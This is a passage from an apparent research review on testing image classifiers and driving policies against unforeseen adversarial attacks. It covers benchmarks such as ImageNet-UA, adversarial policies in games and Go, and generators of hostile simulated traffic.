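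In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared 87 hardened classifiers, using ten kinds of attack at various strengths. Three add ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 noise to the pixels, and three add the same types of noise to the compressed JPEG form of the image. An elastic attack warps the image. The last three add fog, snow or Gabor noise, a texture made of small striped patches.

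The attacker tunes the fog and snow to make the model fail, rather than adding them at random. In the snow attack, a program draws flakes over the picture, and the attacker adjusts the brightness of each flake to cause as much error as possible, using the same gradient search that other attacks use on pixels.

Most of the results are for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes of photographs. For each training picture, the program picks a wrong label at random, searches for a distortion that makes the model give that label, and trains the model on the distorted picture. The search takes 10 steps during training (30 for the elastic attack) and 200 during testing, so the models face a stronger attack in testing than in training. Even so, Kang and colleagues were not confident that the search came close to the worst case for the elastic, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, so the true accuracy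 under those four could be lower than reported.

### How strong should each attack be?

The strength of the test attacks can reverse the result. Kang and colleagues found that training against ℓ∞ noise typically improved robustness to ℓ2 noise when the attacks were small but reduced it when they were larger. Testing only mild attacks or only strong ones could therefore give a misleading answer about whether robustness carries over.

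Attack sizes are also hard to compare, because a snow setting of 4 and a pixel change of 4 measure different things. Kang and colleagues therefore measured each size by the accuracy of a model trained against the same attack. For ℓ∞ noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, that accuracy is 84.6 per cent at size 1, 66.9 per cent at size 8 and 12.9 per cent at size 32. They then chose six sizes of every other attack so that the accuracies of models trained against it followed the ℓ∞ pattern as closely as possible.

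They had to use hardened models to do this. Many attacks make only faint changes to the picture when the model is undefended, even if large changes are allowed, presumably because a faint change is enough to fool the model. The same attack on a hardened model can visibly wreck the picture.

A model *M* then gets a score for each attack *A*, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

$$\text{UAR}(A,M)=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

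Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at size $\varepsilon_k$. ATA is the best accuracy that any specialist with a standard architecture reached at that size. For ℓ∞ noise, the six ATA values average about 60.5 per cent. A model that was not trained on this noise and averages 30 per cent under it therefore scores about 50, meaning it is about half as accurate as the specialists. A score of 100 would mean it matched their average accuracy.

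Driving studies face the same difficulty, since it isn't obvious how hard a lead car has to brake to be as severe a test as a 20-metre radar error. They could use the same solution and measure, for each attack, how often a policy trained against it still crashes.

### What carried over in the first experiments

Quite a lot of robustness carried over to unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues found that an undefended model averaged 14.0 across ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, while one trained against ℓ2 noise averaged 50.7. The trained model scored substantially higher on every attack except fog, even though elastic, snow and Gabor attacks look nothing like ℓ2 noise. Models trained against the attack they were tested on did much better, scoring above 80 and often above 90.

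Fog is the clearest case of robustness failing to carry over. Kang and colleagues got a high score against it only by training on fog itself. Other models fell short because their training hadn't prepared them for fog, not because fog is especially hard to resist. Models trained on fog still classified 64.7 per cent of images correctly under the largest fog attack in the study, while models trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 12.9 per cent correctly under the largest ℓ∞ attack.

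Some of the transfer is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the attacks are closely related. Models that do well against one type of ℓp noise tend to do well against the others, so showing that a model hardened against ℓ2 noise also resists ℓ1 noise adds little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Kang and colleagues found a similar correlation among fog, snow and Gabor noise, which they hadn't expected from looking at the pictures. A set of ten attacks may therefore amount to considerably fewer than ten independent tests.

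Training harder against one attack helped with the others only up to a point. As Kang and colleagues raised the size of the ℓ∞ noise in training to 4, the model's robustness to ℓ∞ noise and its average robustness to the unseen attacks both rose. From size 8 upwards, robustness to ℓ∞ noise kept rising while the average for the unseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would have seen improvement throughout. The same could happen to a developer who trains a driving policy against increasingly aggressive lead cars and tests it only with lead cars.

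Adding a second attack to the training helped little. The table shows models that trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, using whichever did more damage for each picture.

| Training sizes (ℓ∞, ℓ2) | Accuracy with no attack | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against ℓ2 | Average score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 300 | 86.1% | 50.3 | 60.2 | 33.6 |
| 2, 600 | 85.1% | 62.8 | 72.5 | 41.0 |
| 4, 1200 | 81.3% | 72.9 | 81.2 | 46.9 |
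| 8, 2400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| 16, 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

The best average, 50.9, is only 0.2 higher than ℓ2 training achieved alone, and reaching it took twice the computation. The last step in the table is a particularly poor trade-off, because it lowers ordinary accuracy by 8.1 points and raises accuracy against unseen attacks by only 0.1.

Kang and colleagues also trained models against a less similar pair of attacks, ℓ∞ noise and elastic distortion. These models never matched the elastic score of a model trained on moderate elastic distortion alone. They attribute the poor results to overfitting, which set in even at moderate attack sizes. The models learned the attacked training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones.

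### A test with attacks set aside

The study later grew into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The latest version of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), keeps the original title but has new attacks, a new score and models from as late as 2023.

It contains nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each is a function *A* that takes a picture *x* and a list of settings δ and returns a distorted picture. The perturbation set is

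$$S^{A,\varepsilon}_x=\{A(x,\delta)\;:\;\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

so the limit applies to the settings and not to the pixels. In the attack called Wood, for example, the program lays rings like those in a sawn log over the picture, and the settings determine how the rings bend. A small change to the settings can alter a great many pixels by a large amount. Such a picture may lie far outside any ℓp budget although a person still recognises it easily, which Kaufmann and colleagues checked with a study of human viewers.

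Eight attacks form the test. Besides Wood they are:

- JPEG, which changes the compressed form of the picture
- Elastic, which warps it
- Glitch, which cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours in each
- Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over it
- Pixel, which makes parts of it blocky
- Snow, which draws flakes
- Gabor, which adds striped noise

Developers may tune their defences on the other eleven attacks but may not use any of the eight test attacks. This separates development from testing more strictly than most earlier work did. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that studies of robustness to several attacks usually use the same attacks for training and testing. Developers also may not hide the model's gradients, because the attacker has full access to the model.

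The overall score is the model's average accuracy across the eight attacks at medium strength. Unlike the earlier score, it is not divided by what a specialist could achieve, so the two scores are not comparable.

### Hardened models and newer models

The table gives accuracies in per cent for five of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. ResNet-50 is a standard network from the 2010s. ViT-base is a vision transformer, a newer design, and the version tested here was hardened against ℓ∞ noise. DINOv2 is a larger vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, without any hardening against attacks.

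| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ℓ∞-hardened | ResNet-50, ℓ2-hardened | ViT-base, ℓ∞-hardened | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| ℓ∞ noise, size 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
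| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 29.9 |
| Average of the eight unseen attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |

(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 27.7 per cent under ℓ∞ noise. That is also its average over the eight attacks, so it may be a copying error.)

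The three ResNet-50 columns give the fairest comparison, because only the training differs. Hardening against noise helped with all eight unseen attacks, so these results show no sign of the outright exclusion in the theorem. But the ordinary network had almost no accuracy to lose under these attacks, and the hardened ones gained only about 8 to 12 points on average while losing 20 or more on undisturbed pictures. They gained almost nothing against Kaleidoscope and Gabor.

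Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline because of its higher average, 13.9 against 10.0. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the ℓ∞-hardened network averages 10.4 over the other seven attacks and the ℓ2-hardened one 10.2. Kang and colleagues had also found ℓ2 training better, but their unseen attacks included a JPEG attack too. The recommendation may be right, but the evidence for it is narrower than the averages suggest.

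DINOv2 has the best score, although it never trained against an adversary. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another modern network without hardening, got 0.0 per cent right under both ℓ∞ noise and JPEG, yet it averaged 19.2 per cent over the eight attacks, nearly twice the average of the ℓ∞-hardened ResNet-50. Part of the improvement seems to come from how modern networks learn. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt at equal size. The newer one adds a stage of learning without labels and a new kind of layer. At 198 million parameters, it averaged 19.1 per cent, against 10.6 for the older one.

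They conclude that ℓp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. That conflicts with Carlini and colleagues' view that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The conflict is limited, because ConvNeXt-V2-large still gets four in five answers wrong under the unseen attacks, and it would be hard to call that robust. But the result does undermine the use of ℓ∞ accuracy to rank models, since a buyer who chose between these networks that way would often choose the one that does worse against the other attacks.

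All these scores are from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may well do better, but the problem probably remains. In the 2026 experiments by Xie and colleagues described above, even the network built to handle both noise and colour attacks got most of the attacked pictures wrong.

### Averages and attackers who choose

Kaufmann and colleagues' score measures how a model would do if one of the eight attacks were chosen at random. Robust error, as Tramèr and Boneh define it, assumes an attacker who picks the most harmful attack for each picture. The hardened ViT-base averages 25.8 per cent accuracy across the eight attacks, but only 8.1 per cent under Kaleidoscope. Its accuracy against Tramèr and Boneh's attacker would therefore be at most 8.1 per cent, since that attacker could still use Kaleidoscope on every picture where it works. For DINOv2 the corresponding ceiling is 14.2 per cent, its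 accuracy under Snow.

An average over many possible distortions is informative when a camera fault shifts the colours, because nobody has chosen the distortion for its effect on the model. It is less informative when someone wants to make cars crash, because that person can try several attacks in a simulator first and use the one that works.

### Random weather and chosen weather

A car's camera will record real snow far more often than snow designed by an attacker, so Kang and colleagues also tested their hardened models on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with common corruptions such as random fog and snow. Robustness to adversaries generally carried over to these corruptions, but there were exceptions. In some odd cases, the same hardening had opposite effects on robustness to the adversarial and random versions of a distortion.

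Their explanation is that hardened models make more mistakes on undisturbed pictures. Suppose an ordinary network gets 76 per cent right in clear weather and a hardened one 55. If light snow costs the ordinary network 15 points, it still gets 61 per cent right, and the hardened network can't match that even if the snow costs it nothing. Only a much worse distortion makes the hardening worthwhile. (The snow figure is invented for illustration. The accuracies without snow are close to those of the two networks in the table.)

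Much less protection carried over in the other direction, from random changes to adversarial ones. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of simple random alterations of each picture, without any adversary. It raised a ResNet-50's average over Kang and colleagues' unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing ordinary accuracy, but this is still far below the 50.7 from ℓ2 training. The score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its average from 13.4 to 19.0 and its JPEG score from 1.8 to 1.9.

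Even the gain from AugMix may depend on the attacks in the test. On the later benchmark, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, another augmentation method, averaged 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for the ordinary network in the same table. Training with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, gave 6.0 per cent.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of searching for the most damaging ones. The models' accuracy then fell only moderately, and their results correlated with those on ImageNet-C. With the search, accuracy dropped sharply and the results looked more like those for ℓp attacks. So whether somebody has optimised a distortion seems to matter as much as what it looks like. Test drives in real snow, though good evidence of how a vehicle handles real snow, are therefore rather weak evidence of how it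 would handle a pattern of white spots tuned to fool its camera.

### Training against anything a person would not notice

A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect could try to train on a perturbation set broad enough to include most attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training does this by limiting how different the altered picture looks to a person, rather than how much each pixel changes. No formula gives that difference exactly, so the method estimates it by feeding the original and altered pictures into an image classifier and comparing the activity in its internal layers. The training then searches for the most harmful picture whose estimated difference from the original is within the limit.

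Noise, small rotations and colour shifts can all leave a picture looking almost the same to a person, so one perturbation set covers some of each. According to a second paper titled *Position* (2024), on resilience to adversarial examples, the method yields models that withstand ℓp noise, spatial changes and colour changes.

The gain was smaller on the ImageNet-UA attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a hundred classes and found that the average was 26.2 per cent with perceptual training, compared with 22.6 per cent for the best ℓp-hardened network.

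The gain may be modest partly because many of those attacks, such as coloured polygons across a photograph, are easy to see. *Position* criticises the field in general for concentrating on imperceptible changes, although weather and adversarial patches are plainly visible. This criticism applies especially to driving. A sticker on a stop sign can be visible as long as it looks harmless to people walking past, and a limit on perceptual distance would exclude many such stickers from the training.

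Using a classifier to measure what people notice is also somewhat circular. If its internal layers barely respond to a change that people can see, the perturbation set will allow too much of that change, and if they respond strongly to one that people can't see, it will allow too little.

### Keeping the model's features still

Variation regularisation, a method from Dai and colleagues, is designed to keep a model's internal features from changing much when its input changes, rather than to list more attacks. These features are the numbers in the network's later layers, from which the final layer computes the answer. During adversarial training, the method adds a penalty when the features differ widely between permitted versions of the same picture.

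*Position* notes that the theoretical case for this rests on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A simple version of the argument shows what we must assume about the unseen attack.

Let *h*(*x*) be the features of picture *x*, and let the loss be a smooth measure of error instead of a plain right or wrong. Assume that moving the features by a distance *t* changes the loss by at most *Lt*, where *L* is a constant. Then for any perturbation set *T*, including one that nobody has thought of,

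$$\max_{r\in T}\text{loss}(x+r)\ \le\ \text{loss}(x)+L\,\max_{r\in T}\|h(x+r)-h(x)\|$$

The loss on the original picture can't exceed the worst loss under the known set *S*, as long as *S* allows the attacker to leave the picture alone. Averaging over pictures therefore gives

$$R_T-R_S\ \le\ L\,V_T,\qquad V_T=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{r\in T}\|h(x+r)-h(x)\|\Big]$$

where $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the average worst-case losses under the two sets. The unseen attack can do only a little more harm than the known one if it moves the features only a little.

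The argument so far holds for any *T*, but it gives the developer no guarantee, because $V_T$ can't be measured without knowing the attack. Training can reduce only $V_S$, the movement under the known attack. To connect the two, we have to assume that the unseen attack moves the features at most *k* times as much as the known attack does, so that $V_T\le kV_S$. The bound on the extra loss is then $LkV_S$. With *L* = 2 and $V_S$ = 0.1, it is 0.6 if *k* is 3, and 6 if *k* is 30. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3 on the usual scale, so a bound of 6 offers no reassurance.

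No value of *k* works for the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in their MNIST networks. On a black background, the ℓ∞ noise used in training doesn't move these features at all, so their penalty is zero. An ℓ1 attack moves them a lot, and no multiple of zero can bound that movement.

The method helps in experiments. Combined with perceptual training, it raised the average on Kaufmann and colleagues' hundred-class test from 26.2 to 29.5 per cent, the largest improvement they found from this kind of penalty. *Position* objects that a stronger penalty improves robustness to unseen attacks but lowers accuracy on undisturbed pictures, and that when a defence withstands one attack, researchers understand little about which others it will withstand. This means nobody has a good way to estimate *k* in the bound for an attack they haven't seen.

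### Mixing defences, and updating them

Some simpler combinations did about as well. Kaufmann and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, another method of altering training pictures, with ℓ∞ noise of size 4/255, and with both. Average accuracy over the unseen attacks was 15.0 per cent with PixMix alone, 37.3 with ℓ∞ training alone, and 45.1 with both. Adding PixMix to ℓ∞ training also raised accuracy on undisturbed pictures from 89.3 to 91.4 per cent, whereas most defences in these experiments lower it.

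They report an even larger gain for a method by Madaan and colleagues, in which a second network learns what noise to add during training so that the classifier withstands several ℓp attacks. It reached 51.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 21.4 for what they call the best ℓp baseline. However, their own table of CIFAR-10 networks hardened against ℓp attacks lists averages of 41.5 and 45.8. If those are the right baselines, the gain is about 5 points instead of 30. Two networks trained with ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise on a much larger set of generated pictures also reached about 51 per cent, so extra data may help as much as learning what noise to add.

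Developers could also retrain the model whenever somebody publishes a new attack, instead of trying to cover unseen attacks in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that this already happens with ad blockers. Advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads, and the new ads get through until the blockers' developers respond.

This delay is a nuisance for an ad blocker, but a vehicle would spend it on the road with a known weakness, after a period of unknown length in which only the attacker knew of it. Preparing the response also takes time. Kang and colleagues needed at least 192 GPU-hours to harden one network on ImageNet-100, about a day on a machine with eight of their graphics processors, while testing it against one attack took one GPU-hour. Training on the new attack together with the old ones takes more computing time, and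 their results with pairs of attacks suggest that the updated model may lose some of its earlier robustness.

### How unseen were the unseen attacks?

The models in these experiments had not trained on the test attacks, but the experimenters knew all of them. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their eight core attacks for their diversity and their effectiveness against models of different sizes. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but the eight attacks are not a random sample of what attackers will do, so the average accuracy over them does not estimate accuracy against the next attack.

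If we predict a model's accuracy under one of the eight attacks from its average over the other seven, the prediction can be far too high or far too low. The hardened ViT-base averages 28.3 per cent over the seven attacks other than Kaleidoscope, but its accuracy under Kaleidoscope is 8.1 per cent. It averages 22.0 per cent over the seven attacks other than JPEG, but its accuracy under JPEG is 52.6 per cent.

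The choice of attacks can also decide which model ranks first. On JPEG, Wood and Snow, the hardened ViT-base averages 42.3 per cent and DINOv2 averages 22.7. On the remaining five attacks, ViT-base averages 15.9 and DINOv2 averages 30.7. Two laboratories that each tested only one of these groups would have given opposite advice about whether to harden a model against noise. Testing more attacks would reduce this risk, but it takes time. *Position* notes that even ImageNet-UA, which introduced eighteen new attacks, evaluates models on only eight attacks, at three strengths, to keep the evaluation manageable.

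Publishing the test also lets developers prepare for it. The code for all nineteen attacks is public, and the rule against using the eight core attacks is voluntary. Even developers who follow it can read how the attacks work and favour designs that seem likely to resist them. The first models tested, such as DINOv2, could not have been designed with the test in mind, so their scores are in this respect better evidence of robustness to unseen attacks than those of any later defence.

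The nineteen attacks share three features that a real attack need not have. They all alter a stored digital image, they leave its correct label unchanged, and they have settings that a gradient search can adjust, which Kaufmann and colleagues required so that the tests would run fast. On the ladder from new strategies to unimagined attacks, moving from pixel noise to polygons is a shorter step than it looks, since both reach the model through its pixels. None of these experiments includes anything like a car braking hard in front of the ego vehicle, which acts through a different channel and changes what the policy should do.

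## Driving simulations with hostile traffic: training against one adversary, testing against others

An attacker who can't tamper with a policy's sensors can still attack it through behavior the sensors detect. The clearest evidence that this is hard to defend against comes from games, where an attacker can keep training new opponents against the same policy.

### A precedent from games

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied policies that control simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against old versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze its policy, as developers of safety-critical systems usually do before release, and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error. The new blocker had no access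 to the runner's weights and trained for less than 3 per cent as long.

The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker, and it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. To check that the sight of the blocker was responsible, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the same blocker. Training had found particular positions that made this runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

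Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play well against the normal blocker. Retraining against both blockers helped, though the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against each retrained runner. These blockers won at least as often as the earlier new blocker had against the original runner, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

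Gleave and colleagues were somewhat encouraged because the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent, which forced the next attacker to use physical contact. They suggested that many rounds of retraining might eventually protect a policy against a range of adversaries.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later tested that idea in the game of Go by attacking KataGo, a program that plays far better than people do. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it because the program misjudges the danger. The attack works even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

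KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring-building adversary still won 65 per cent of games against the version from December 2023. The developers then added positions from that adversary too, but another one, which used a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's against the undefended program, so the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo still lost most of its games to a type of attack its developers knew about and had trained against repeatedly.

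These results don't carry over directly to driving. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss because even the best policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving. For example, a car that is free to ram others will sometimes succeed. They also found that adversaries did much worse when they controlled fewer of the victim's inputs, as they did when the wrestlers were four-legged robots instead of humanoids. The car-following policy described earlier receives only three numbers, so it should be among the easier policies to harden.

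### Training the car-following policy

Kuutti and colleagues hardened that policy with a method they call adversarially robust control (ARC). The adversary in the lead car learns by reducing a loss $\mathcal L_A$, which falls as the adversary gets better at closing the gap. The follower has no reward of its own, and training changes its weights to increase $\mathcal L_A$. The adversary receives the follower's pedal command as an extra input so that the training program can calculate how each of the follower's weights affects this loss.

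A follower that cares only about this would do best to stay far away from every other car. Kuutti and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$\mathcal L_P=-\mathcal L_A+\lambda\,\big|a^P-a^{IL}\big|$$

The follower is trained to minimize $\mathcal L_P$, where $a^P$ is its pedal command and $a^{IL}$ is the command that the original policy, before hardening, would have given in the same situation. The added term, called a distillation loss and weighted by λ, penalizes the difference between the two commands. If the original policy would have pressed the gas at 0.2 and the hardened one brakes at −0.3, the difference is 0.5. The follower should therefore depart from the original policy only where doing so hinders the adversary enough to outweigh the penalty.

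Kuutti and colleagues then tested each finished policy against five new adversaries in the 2,500-episode test described earlier. An episode lasts five minutes or until a crash. They also tested each policy in ordinary highway traffic. The last column of the table appears to give the average number of collisions per adversary.

| Adversaries used in training | Average headway in ordinary traffic | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions with a new adversary |
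|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One, fixed, without the distillation loss | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One, fixed | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One, learning alongside the policy | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5, learning alongside | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10, learning alongside | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
| 25, learning alongside | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50, learning alongside | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

Training against one fixed adversary, with the distillation loss, was worse than no hardening. The policy crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes against a new adversary and also started crashing in ordinary traffic. It had adapted to one lead car's behavior. Training the adversary alongside the policy restored safe driving in ordinary traffic, but the policy still crashed more often against new adversaries than the original policy did. Hardening can therefore fail to carry over, and can even do harm, when only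 the lead car's strategy changes.

The only policy with no collisions would rank first on collisions alone, but it avoided hitting the lead car by hardly following it. It kept an average headway of 21 seconds, or about 585 metres. On a real highway, other drivers would move into a gap that size, and the policy would presumably drop back again each time.

The distillation loss largely corrected the overcautious driving, bringing the fixed-adversary policy's headway down to 3.3 seconds, but not the overfitting. Correcting that required training against a variety of adversaries that kept learning. The results don't show whether a variety of adversaries would have prevented overcautious driving without the distillation loss, because every policy trained against several adversaries also used that loss.

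With 25 adversaries, collisions fell from 800 to 78, but with 50 they rose again. Kuutti and colleagues think this is because every policy trained for the same total of 2,500 episodes. Doubling the number of adversaries from 25 to 50 cut the average from 100 episodes per adversary to 50, which may be too few for the policy to learn how to counter them.

The 78 collisions amount to about 3 per cent of episodes, but this average includes early episodes, when the new adversary was still learning. The first collision came after 1,146 episodes on average, compared with 245 for the original policy. If all 78 collisions happened after that point, the policy crashed in nearly 6 per cent of the remaining episodes. An adversary trained for longer might cause collisions more often. All the new adversaries also shared their reward, their limits and most of their network design with the ones used in training.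 ARC therefore gives good evidence of robustness to new strategies from adversaries similar to those used in training, up to a certain amount of training for the new adversary.

### Opponents that only drive differently

Most unfamiliar behaviour on the road comes from drivers who aren't trying to attack anyone. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Moustafa and Dusparic, 2025) studies a mild version of this in a simulator for small racing cars. The opponents follow a precomputed racing line, and two settings determine how fast they drive and how sharply they steer. Both settings varied between −0.15 and 0.15 during training. The tests covered 49 combinations between −0.3 and 0.3, with 50 laps for each.

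The experiments compared three learning methods on two tracks, with either one opponent or three. All three learn a model of how the world changes and use it to plan. DreamerV3, the standard method, receives only a laser scan of the surroundings. cRSSM also receives the opponents' settings, and cMask learns when to ignore those settings.

The policies collided with opponents more often outside the training range in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On one track with three opponents, DreamerV3's collisions rose from 15.0 to 19.1 per 50 laps, and cRSSM's from 3.7 to 10.5. These opponents were neither hostile nor very unusual, so a fairly small change in driving style reduced robustness, even though nobody had searched for a style that would cause collisions.

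The size of the decline in performance can be a misleading measure of transfer. Collisions rose by 186 per cent for cRSSM, the worst relative change in the study, yet it still had far fewer collisions in the unfamiliar races than either of the other methods. A buyer would want to know both the final collision rate and the change.

The racing policies also drove rather poorly, completing only about half a lap on average before an episode ended. Two of the three methods received the opponents' settings as an input, which Moustafa and Dusparic acknowledge as a limitation. A real car would have to infer other drivers' styles from their behavior.

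### How programs generate hostile traffic

After new strategies, the next step is to test a policy against a new generator of attacks. Two recent studies compare several generators in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, a learned policy drives the ego vehicle, and a generator replaces the recorded path of another vehicle with one meant to cause trouble. For comparison, both studies also train policies on log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

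CAT (Zhang et al., 2023) is the oldest of the three learned generators. It starts with plausible paths for another vehicle and favours those most likely to lead to a collision with the ego vehicle. Its model of traffic stays fixed while the driving policy learns.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, introduced SAGE to make such paths more realistic. Earlier generators sometimes produced cars that spun on the spot or made turns no real car could make. SAGE starts with a model trained to produce ordinary traffic, samples several paths for each scene and ranks them in pairs. Any path that respects the road map ranks above any path that does not, such as one through a building, however dangerous the invalid path is. Among valid paths, the ranking rewards danger and penalises unnatural behaviour. The model then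 learns to make the higher-ranked paths more likely.

Nie and colleagues train two versions of this model, one that leans towards danger and one that leans towards realism, and mix their weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

This λ is unrelated to the one in ARC. Moving it from 0 to 1 makes the traffic steadily more aggressive without any retraining. When the ego vehicle only repeats its recorded path, 16.3 per cent of scenes end in a crash at the mildest setting, 50.4 per cent at the middle setting and 76.2 per cent at the most aggressive. When Nie and colleagues train a driving policy with SAGE, they gradually make the attacks more aggressive and more frequent.

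*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the generator keeps learning as the driving policy improves. Unlike CAT, which searches for collisions, ADV-0 searches for any failure that lowers the ego vehicle's total reward, including stalling at a junction or leaving its route.

The method has two alternating stages. In the first, the generator proposes a number of paths for the other vehicle, and the program estimates the reward $\hat J_k$ that the ego vehicle would earn against path *k*. Simulating every path would take too long, so the program checks each one against routes that the ego vehicle took recently in the same scene. It then picks a path at random with probability

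$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that three paths would give the ego vehicle rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. With τ = 0.1, the program chooses the first path about 88 per cent of the time, the second about 12 per cent, and the third almost never. With τ = 5, it chooses all three about equally often. The generator also learns from these rankings to produce harmful paths more often, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary traffic. In the second stage, the generator stays fixed while the driving policy trains against it.

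Results were best at τ = 0.1. Always choosing the worst path produced worse policies, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the policy early in training. At τ = 5, the attacks were close to random variation in traffic, and the policies were also worse than at τ = 0.1. This is evidence that choosing harmful paths improves training by more than the variety it adds, although a policy can learn less from an adversary that is too effective.

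### The first cross-evaluation

A cross-evaluation tests each trained policy against attacks from generators it didn't train with. Nie and colleagues tested four policies on scenes from CAT and from a rule-based generator. The speeds in the last column come from a separate test with SAGE at its most aggressive.

| Policy trained with | Crashes, CAT scenes | Route completed, CAT scenes | Crashes, rule-based scenes | Route completed, rule-based scenes | Average speed, SAGE scenes |
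|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 45.4% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 64.2% | 8.77 m/s |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 56.9% | 29.3% | 55.6% | 5.99 m/s |
| CAT attacks | 29.8% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 63.3% | 6.85 m/s |
| SAGE attacks | 30.7% | 67.8% | 33.4% | 65.5% | 8.98 m/s |

The policies trained with CAT and with rule-based attacks each did best against the attacks they were trained on, but they also crashed less often than the log-replay policy against attacks they hadn't been trained on. We can compare each gain with that of the specialist, the policy trained on the attack being tested, much as Kang and colleagues did for image attacks. On CAT's scenes, training with CAT reduced crashes by 15.6 points and training with rule-based attacks reduced them by 10.6, about two thirds as much. On rule-based scenes, training with CAT achieved only about 43 per cent of the specialist's gain. SAGE training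 achieved about 94 per cent of the specialist's gain on CAT's scenes and 76 per cent on rule-based ones.

These fractions are rough. On CAT's scenes, the two specialists' crash rates differ by 5.0 points, with reported standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. On rule-based scenes they differ by 9.6 points, with standard deviations of just over 4. The larger gap is better evidence that each policy has partly adapted to its own generator, but it is still one comparison.

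Some of the apparent transfer may also come from driving slowly. In SAGE's scenes, the policy trained with rule-based attacks averaged about 22 kilometres per hour, nearly a third slower than the log-replay policy. It also completed about 10 percentage points less of its route in CAT's scenes. A slow car has more time to react to any hostile vehicle, whatever algorithm controls it. This improves safety, but a developer could get some of the same benefit by lowering the speed limit. ARC's 21-second headway is a more extreme case of the same side effect.

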